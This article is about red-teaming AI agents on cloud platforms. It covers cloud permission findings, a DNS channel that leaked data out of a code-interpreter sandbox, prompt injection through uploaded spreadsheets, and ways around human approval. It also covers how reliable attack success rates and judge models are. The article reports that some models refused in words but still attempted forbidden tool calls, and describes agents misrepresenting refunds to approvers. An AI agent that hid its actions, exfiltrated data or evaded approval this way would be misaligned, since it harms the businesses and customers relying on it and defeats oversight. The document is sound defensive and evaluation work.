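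Unit 42's attack starts from an agent the attacker already controls, and the study doesn't show how to gain that control through chat. In the published screenshots, the agent's own code requests the login token for the image store.

AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It also told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". An agent that already runs with the broad role keeps that access until someone replaces the role.

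AWS now recommends the newer AgentCore CLI for new projects, but its security guide gives the same warning about the policies the CLI creates. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* contains a much narrower role for agents that run in containers. That role can't read memories, use interpreters or call other agents. It can still download any container image stored in the account in the same region, so the first step of Unit 42's attack would work. AWS's production example for the toolkit limits the agent to its own image.

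### Data leaving the Code Interpreter sandbox

A prompt injection can influence the programs that an agent writes and runs in AgentCore's Code Interpreter, so the interpreter needs strict limits. AWS originally said that its Sandbox mode provided "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust and Unit 42 separately found a gap in that isolation through DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

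The sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups. Looking up a domain name sends a query to a server chosen by the domain's owner. If the attacker owns the domain, code in the sandbox can add stolen text to the front of the name and look it up. The attacker then reads the text in the server's log.

BeyondTrust also used the replies to send commands to the sandbox, hiding up to three characters in each IP address its server returned. This let the researchers control the sandbox and copy invented customer records and access keys from a storage bucket. They could read the bucket only because the interpreter's role allowed it.

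The attacker first has to get code running in the interpreter. In BeyondTrust's early tests, the researchers submitted commands through their own AWS access. A more realistic scenario uses a spreadsheet containing instructions for the agent. If the agent's model reads the spreadsheet before writing a program, it may include the attacker's steps in the program it writes. An attacker who can upload a file in the chat might therefore need no account or prior control. But BeyondTrust doesn't name the model or report how often this worked, so its evidence that data can get out of the sandbox is stronger than its evidence that an attacker can get hostile code in.

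A customer who can see the program's output may not need DNS, because the agent could print the stolen data in the chat. The DNS channel is more useful to an attacker who can't see the chat, such as a supplier who sends the shop a malicious spreadsheet that an employee then uploads.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, withdrew it within weeks, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It said that the sandbox needed DNS to reach Amazon's storage service, S3, and recommended that customers who needed complete isolation use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network they control. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the DNS channel in Sandbox mode on 15 April.

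An independent test supports this account. On 26 April, Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) tried the same lookups in all three of the interpreter's network modes. Sandbox mode no longer resolved outside names, but VPC mode did, even though the private network had no route to the internet. Amazon's DNS firewall blocked the lookups when set to allow only a short list of names.

A customer who followed AWS's advice to switch to VPC mode but didn't set up the firewall could therefore have been less protected than one who stayed in Sandbox mode. Gebala didn't run a server to receive stolen data, so the test shows an open channel but not a complete theft.

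Sandbox mode also allows access to S3, which AWS's *Resource management* lists as a feature. Gebala suggests that an attacker could copy data to their own bucket if the interpreter's role permits it, but didn't test this. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *Global S3 access in AgentCore code interpreters creates C2 risk*, Sonrai Security found that S3 can also serve as a hidden channel for controlling code in the sandbox. Customers should therefore limit which buckets the interpreter can use.

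### When a chat message is enough

Short reports of such findings often leave out what the attacker must already have. The summary in OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) states that the flaw lets attackers steal data but omits that they must first run code in the interpreter. It also calls the flaw unpatched, which was true on 16 March, when the summary was dated, but not a month later.

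Some attacks on AgentCore don't involve a conversation with the agent. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that anyone with AWS permission to use an interpreter could collect the interpreter's credentials and use them outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's network limits don't apply. AWS called this access expected behaviour and said customers were responsible for limiting the interpreter's role. After the report, AWS published its guide to credentials.

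BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a similar attack on the agent. A single AWS permission lets an attacker who holds it run commands in the agent's virtual machine and collect the agent's credentials. The commands don't pass through the model or its guardrails, so a prompt filter can't stop them and a probe that only sends chat messages can't find the weakness. Amazon's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission.

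Another weakness might have let an attacker steal credentials through a chat message. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service answered simple web requests without requiring a session token. If an agent had a tool that could open any web address, an attacker might have persuaded the agent to open the service's internal address and include the credentials in its reply. Requiring a token makes this harder because the tool must first send a different kind of request to get one. Unit 42 explained the risk but didn't attack an agent this way. Newly deployed agents have required the token since 14 February 2026, but developers may need to turn off the old method on earlier ones.

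| Finding | What the attacker needs first | Could a chat message be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's default service agent (Unit 42) | Permission to deploy an agent, or a developer who deploys a malicious one | No, but a message can trigger the malicious tool once it is in place |
| Replacing a Google agent's code (Shparaga and Hasson) | An account that can update agents | No |
| Control of a Ray machine (Shparaga and Hasson) | An account with read-only access | No |
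| AgentCore toolkit's default role (Unit 42) | Control of one agent | Not shown |
| DNS channel in Sandbox mode (BeyondTrust, Unit 42) | Code running in the interpreter | Possibly, through prompt injection, until AWS closed the channel |
| Stealing an interpreter's credentials (Sonrai Security) | AWS permission to use the interpreter | Not by the method shown |
| Running commands in an agent's machine (BeyondTrust) | One AWS permission | No |
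| Metadata service without a token (Unit 42) | An agent whose tool can open internal addresses | Possibly, but not demonstrated |

### Combining a probe with a permission review

Testers can probe an agent to show that an attacker is able to misuse a tool, then review the agent's permissions to see how much damage could follow. The review requires access to the cloud account but no messages to the agent.

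Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on AgentCore and adds a code interpreter to calculate partial refunds from spreadsheets that business customers upload. The tester sends 200 attacks, and 12 succeed, an attack success rate of 6%. In 9 of them, the agent looks up a stranger's order. In the other 3, a malicious spreadsheet causes the agent to run the attacker's code in the interpreter.

The tester then lists which actions the agent's role and the interpreter's role each allow, and on which resources. Asterisks need particular attention because they mean "all" in Amazon's policies. AWS says that its IAM Access Analyzer can draft a narrower role from the actions in the account's logs. The logs should come from ordinary use, because a draft based on the test run could include permissions that only the attacks used.

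The tester compares two possible setups. In the narrow setup, the agent's role can call the model, write logs, and use two functions that look up or refund a single order. The interpreter's role can read and write only the bucket that holds uploaded spreadsheets, much like an example policy in AWS's guide to credentials. In the broad setup, the agent and the interpreter both use the toolkit role that BeyondTrust and Unit 42 described. The broad setup is plausible because BeyondTrust found public code examples that gave interpreters that role.

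| What the attacker controls | Reach with narrow roles | Reach with broad roles |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool (9 attacks) | One stranger's order per call | One stranger's order per call |
| Code in the interpreter (3 attacks) | All uploaded spreadsheets | Every storage bucket, DynamoDB database and stored password in the account, plus other agents' images and memories |
| Code in the agent's own machine (no attacks) | The lookup and refund functions, without the agent's instructions | The same as code in the interpreter, because both use the same role |

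The attack success rate is 6% in both setups. The broad role doesn't make the 9 lookup attacks more dangerous, because the tool still fetches only one order at a time. It does make the 3 spreadsheet attacks far more dangerous, although the attacker still needs a way to get the data out, such as the chat reply or an interpreter with internet access.

The shop could restrict the interpreter further by running it without a role. BeyondTrust notes that this is possible and leaves the interpreter with no credentials to steal. Calculating a partial refund doesn't require access to the cloud account, and the agent could copy the one spreadsheet it needs into the sandbox.

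Even with the narrow role, code in the agent's machine could call the lookup function with any customer's number (last row of the table), though no attack got that far. To prevent this, the function could require a signed token from the shop's login service that proves which customer is logged in. AWS recommends such tokens in production because AgentCore verifies their signature and expiry date but accepts a plain user ID without checking it.

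A list of permissions can overstate what an identity can reach. On Google's platform, the account's permissions and the token's scopes, which limit the services the token can be used with, must both allow an action. Unit 42 found that the default scopes for Google's agents covered Gmail and Google Drive, but the service agent had no permission to read data there. On the Ray machine, Shparaga and Hasson found that the service agent had permission to issue credentials for other accounts, but its token's scopes blocked this.

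The tester should confirm important findings on a copy of the agent. One way is to put an invented record in a bucket that the agent has no reason to read, then try to open it using the agent's identity. If the record opens, the agent has more access than it needs. If the attempt is blocked, the tester should note which rule blocked it, because someone might later remove that rule. The same method works on Google's platform with the agent's service account or agent identity, and on Foundry with the agent's Entra account.

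After the shop narrows the roles, the tester should repeat the attacks and send ordinary requests too, because a missing permission could stop legitimate refunds. The attack success rate may stay at 6%, since the agent is as easy to mislead as before.

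## How far the scores can be trusted

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much damage an attack could do. A figure such as 6% can also be wrong, because the scorer may misclassify results and a small test can easily miss attacks that succeed only occasionally.

### Four kinds of evidence

To decide whether an attack worked, a scorer can search the agent's reply for a pattern, ask a judge model for a verdict, look for a tool call in the trace, or check whether a record changed in the system behind the tool. Any of these can produce a false positive (a success that didn't happen) or a false negative (a success that the scorer missed). The refund agent could produce all eight errors:

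| Evidence | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the reply | The agent invents an account number, and the scorer counts a leak | The agent declines politely after looking up a stranger's order |
| Judge model's verdict | The agent refuses and explains how refund fraud works, and the judge objects to the explanation | The judge doesn't know the $100 limit and accepts a $150 refund as normal |
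| Tool call in the trace | The agent requests a $900 refund, but the payment system rejects it | The agent makes nine refunds of $100, each of which looks acceptable |
| Changed record | An employee refunds the same order during the test | The agent pays the $900 to a different account from the one the attacker named |

Microsoft's data-leak test looks for sensitive formats "regardless of whether the data is real or hallucinated", so it can count an invented account number as a leak. Searching for the exact values of planted records avoids this error.

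An agent's polite refusal can hide a forbidden action, and this happens often enough to matter. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in fields such as finance and medicine, then asked for data the models weren't supposed to retrieve. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but also queried the clinical data and exported a document. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%.

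Testing a model in a plain chat can also miss unsafe behavior. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models tools and requests that matched harmful ones the models had refused in chat. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call. The new requests also named the tools, so the change in wording may account for part of the effect.

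Judge models can wrongly flag safe replies or miss unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 replies and found that it had wrongly flagged 43 safe replies and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as advice on prevention. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) more often missed violations. Out of 270 replies, it missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 safe replies. The study reports the misses as 9.6% of all replies, but its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the violations.

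A second judge helps check the first one's scores, though it may make the same mistakes. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to re-score 178 stored attacks that Claude Haiku had already judged. The two models gave the same verdict (success, partial success or failure) on 89.3% of them. GPT-5.4 found at least partial success in 11 of the 86 attacks that Haiku had marked as failures.

Checks on tool calls give the same result every time, but a rule can still be wrong. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 147 of 3,887 legitimate runs (3.8%), and DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of the 147. In one flagged run, a user asked only for a logging setting. The model found it, then called the tool again without naming a setting, which requested the whole configuration. The second call was careless, but nobody had attacked the model. The study also counts forbidden calls that a separate control blocks.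 This is reasonable for measuring what a model attempts, but it overstates what an attacker would gain.

A changed record is usually the best evidence of financial loss. However, an attack that only reads a stranger's order changes no records, and strict checks can miss serious failures. *AgentArmor* (2025) criticises the check in AgentDojo, the benchmark that CAISI used. If an attacker wants an agent to forward all unread emails and the agent leaves one out, AgentDojo counts the attack as unsuccessful. A transfer to the wrong account fails the same kind of check, as *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes, even though the shop would still have lost the money.

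The best remedy is to combine several kinds of evidence and keep the results separate. In *LivePI* (2026), the judge uses the full trace and any evidence from the surrounding systems to decide whether the attack influenced the agent and whether it achieved its goal. Zhou and colleagues also recommend checking both the outcome and the trace, because a tool call may advance an attack without completing it. Published scores often lack this detail. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on yes-or-no checks.

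### Twenty failed attacks and fifty tries

Microsoft's *Task 01*, a workshop exercise for its scanner, asks users to confirm that all 20 attacks in a first scan failed. The scan sends five prompts in each of four categories of harmful text. Its target is a few lines of code that return the same refusal to every message, so the result shows only that the scanner runs. The exercise then repeats the scan on a real model and tells users to expect all 20 attacks to fail again.

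For a real model, 20 failed attacks out of 20 are weak evidence of safety. If each attack had a 14% chance of working, all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only true success rates above about 14%. Each category has just five prompts, so five failed attacks in one category rule out only rates above about 45%.

Running more attacks narrows the range. If 200 attacks all fail, the upper limit is about 1.5%, and it takes 299 failures in a row to get it below 1%. This assumes that the attacks are a random sample of the ones that matter. Real attackers choose their own messages, so even 299 failures from a standard list don't limit what a determined customer could achieve.

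Microsoft also contradicts itself in the exercise, telling users that every attack on the real model should be unsuccessful but that some results will be labeled "Succeeded" even though the model's safety features stopped it from complying. Users should therefore read the model's replies before treating the scan as a baseline.

A low success rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. A tester who sends the same attack five times has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of seeing it fail every time, and would then probably record it as harmless.

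This holds only if the tries are independent. Suppose 5 of 100 different attacks always work and the other 95 never do. The average success rate is again 5%, but repeating the attacks 50 times doesn't make any more of them work. Testers should therefore report the success rate of each attack as well as the average.

### When most reported successes are false

Judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 probes and 2% of them succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

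| | Probes | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 18 |
| Failures | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged results (27%) are real. The reported attack success rate, 6.7%, is more than three times the true rate. The same judge's flags would be much more reliable on a weak agent. If half the probes succeeded, it would flag 475 results, of which 450 would be real.

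Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

expected score = c × s + f × (1 − s)

Here *s* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In the example, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067.

Judge errors can also hide an improvement. If the shop's repairs cut the agent's true rate from 2% to 1%, the expected score under the formula falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%. If the shop eliminates every weakness, the expected score is still 5%.

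A tester who knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate from the score, but small changes in those error rates change the estimate a lot. With a score of 6.7%, a false-alarm rate of 4% implies a true rate of about 3.1%, whereas a false-alarm rate of 6% implies about 0.8%. Reading all 67 flagged results is more reliable and would take perhaps an afternoon. It wouldn't find the two successes that the judge missed among the other 933 results, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably miss them too. Checking the mock tools' logs would be a better way to find them.

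Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If the judge's errors are independent, the same calculation as before gives an attack that never works a 92% chance of at least one false success in 50 tries.

### Why scores from different tools don't compare

Suppose the shop runs one copy of its refund agent on Foundry and another on AgentCore. Microsoft's scanner reports a 6% attack success rate for the first, and garak reports 3% for the second. The shop can't conclude that the AgentCore copy is safer.

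Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must be estimates of the same quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it. They found that published studies often don't meet these conditions.

One study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an existing one. But it gave the new method 392 tries per request and counted the best reply, while the old one got a single try. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of working on each try would count as a success 98% of the time.

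To test repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests from another study to Llama 2. They sent each one 50 times, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in the original study reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between these figures isn't reliable, but much of the apparent power of the sophisticated methods could have come from repetition.

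The requests can also make a score meaningless. Many of those 160 were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities and judged that only one clearly did, so answering the other nine might not have been wrong.

The red-teaming tools the shop might use differ in similar ways. Agent Breaker stops attacking an agent's tool after its first success, and Palo Alto Networks' scores of 11 and 71 are risk ratings.

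A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each system have a 50% chance of working, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected scores are still 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Differences in how the two systems phrase their refusals could be enough to cause these different error rates.

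Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found a similar problem in practice when they applied eight scoring methods to the same replies from two Llama models under attack. For Llama 3's 520 replies, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. A person who read all 520 put the rate at 5.0%.

The two classifiers also differed on which model was more vulnerable. The classifier with the low figure missed many fake news stories and fake reviews written by Llama 3, so it rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, though that difference could be due to chance. The other classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, and rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the models. But one person assigned them all, so they are only a reference point and may contain errors.

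Large differences are more trustworthy. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables a model's ability to refuse. It scored far higher than the other attack under all eight scoring methods, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

An agent can also score well because it rarely acts. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. *Render Before Reading* also reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but that the agent often put off financial tasks when it lacked details.

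An agent's instructions can affect its score as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when it was instructed to check that each action was authorised, and in 16% when it was encouraged to use tools. If the shop's two copies have even slightly different instructions, any difference in their scores may be due to the wording rather than the platform.

To compare the platforms fairly, the shop should give both copies the same model, instructions and mock tools, then send both the same attacks and ordinary requests the same number of times. It should use the mock tools' logs to determine success wherever possible. If the result still depends on a judge, Wan and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a small set of human labels and trying a second scoring method.

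### Measuring an attack inside the agent

A single score for the final reply doesn't show where an attack succeeded or failed. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, measured attacks at three points inside NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. This agent summarises uploaded documents and web search results, refines the summary and then produces a final report.

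The team wrote 22 scenarios, prepared 21 attacks for each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They took a measurement after each of the three steps, which gave 6,930 measurements. Each measurement was a risk score from 0 to 1, and a partial success could earn 0.5, so the averages aren't attack success rates.

To test indirect attacks, the researchers inserted hostile text directly into the search results. The scores therefore overstate how often an outsider would succeed, because a real attacker would first have to get the agent to find the text. Skipping that step makes failed attacks easier to interpret, since they can't be explained by the search missing the text and so show that the model resisted it.

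| Type of attack | After the first summary | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in the user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect, in the search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The later steps removed more than half of the risk from indirect attacks but none of the risk from direct ones. The first step often let hostile text through, but a tester who looked only at the final report would see 0.17 and might credit the model with resisting that text. If a developer later dropped the refining step to save time, the risk could rise again.

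The two rows aren't directly comparable, because the direct and indirect attacks had different goals. Half of the direct scenarios asked for information about making methamphetamine, while many indirect ones tried to plant links, false figures or biased advice. Rewriting a report several times might well remove a planted link but leave the report's main topic intact.

The judge model is another reason for caution. It gave exactly the same score as human labellers on 76.8% of the 99 final reports they labelled. Its average score was 0.27 and theirs was 0.30, so it slightly understated the risk. The rise from 0.42 to 0.44 is too small to mean much given the judge's accuracy. The fall from 0.38 to 0.17 is much larger, but the researchers checked the judge only on final reports. If it makes different errors on early summaries, that difference could account for part of the fall.

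Averages also hid rare successes. In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one run succeeded. When the team told the final step not to include unrelated links or text, the average risk in the most vulnerable scenarios fell by about half, but at least one attack succeeded completely in each.

In a separate experiment with 2,200 harmful requests, a small filter model and extra instructions cut the attack success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%. The researchers used a different model from the filter as the judge. This was sensible, because a model would probably approve anything it had already let through as the filter. The choice of judge still affected the result, since the three models they considered agreed only 66% of the time.

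The study didn't test attacks spread over several messages, or tool misuse, since the assistant's tools could only search. Its figures are therefore weak evidence about a refund agent, but its method is useful. Lakera has since contributed the method to NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Agent Toolkit, with a sample shopping agent. The sample report measures only that agent's final reply, so testers need to add measuring points to see how an attack spreads through a more complex agent. On a hosted agent, a mock tool can insert the hostile text and the trace can supply the measurements.

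### What a year of human attacks found

All of these scores cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents by the company's red team and adds seven types of failure to a list the team first published in April 2025.

Two of the new types involve outside components. In a supply chain compromise, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent uses, such as a plugin or a prompt template. Plugin abuse exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, the best known of which is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An attacker might, for example, write a malicious tool description.

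Goal hijacking redirects an agent through instructions that look like part of its task. In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent gives a false identity or false permissions, and another agent accepts them. In session context contamination, information that an attacker introduces early in a session distorts later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. The remaining additions are visual attacks on agents that operate a screen and disclosure of an agent's tools or internal design.

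The red team succeeded most consistently by bypassing human approval, an older type on the list. Some attackers wore down the approver with repeated requests. Others exploited agents that decide for themselves when to ask for approval. Still others split an action into steps that didn't individually seem to need it. Indirect injection and memory poisoning were also common, often together.

Microsoft gives no success rates and doesn't say how many agents the team attacked, so the account can't show how common each failure is among agents in general. It is still useful for checking what automated tools leave out:

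| Failure type | Microsoft's scanner | Agent Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing human approval | Partly, by checking for actions without confirmation | No specific test |
| Indirect injection | Yes, through mock tools | No |
| Memory poisoning | No test across sessions | No test across sessions |
| Supply chain compromise | No | No |
| Goal hijacking | Partly, through injection and task adherence | Partly, through direct messages |
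| Inter-agent trust escalation | No, connected agents unsupported | No specific test |
| Visual attacks | No, computer use unsupported | No |
| Session context contamination | Doubtful, since Microsoft calls two of its three agent tests single-turn | No, each attack starts a new conversation |
| Plugin abuse | Hostile tool results, but only from supported tools | No |
| Disclosure of tools and design | No specific test | May ask for the tools, but doesn't score the answer |

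Most of the missed failures occur only when an attacker takes several steps or controls something other than the user's message. Microsoft warns that testing a model alone won't reveal trust escalation, session contamination, or approval bypasses that need no action from a person after the agent starts. An agent could therefore still have serious weaknesses in any of these areas despite the scanner's 0% on prohibited actions.

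Attempts to make an agent disclose its instructions and tool names are easier to automate, and Palo Alto Networks' generic list already included them. Microsoft's red team found that it first had to learn such details for many of its most damaging attacks, and it often did so just by asking. This is some evidence that profiling an agent helps an attacker, although the red team didn't compare attacks with and without that information.

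Approval bypass is the most worrying gap for the refund agent. If a hostile email makes the agent ask an employee to approve a $900 refund, the scanner may count the attack as failed, even if the agent describes the refund as a "routine correction".

Microsoft recommends building the approval message from the tool call rather than from the agent's description. The shop can test this automatically by sending attacks that lead to approval requests and checking that each request shows the true amount and recipient. It can also count how many requests an attacker can trigger in an hour. Testing whether tired employees notice a bad request would require an exercise with real people.
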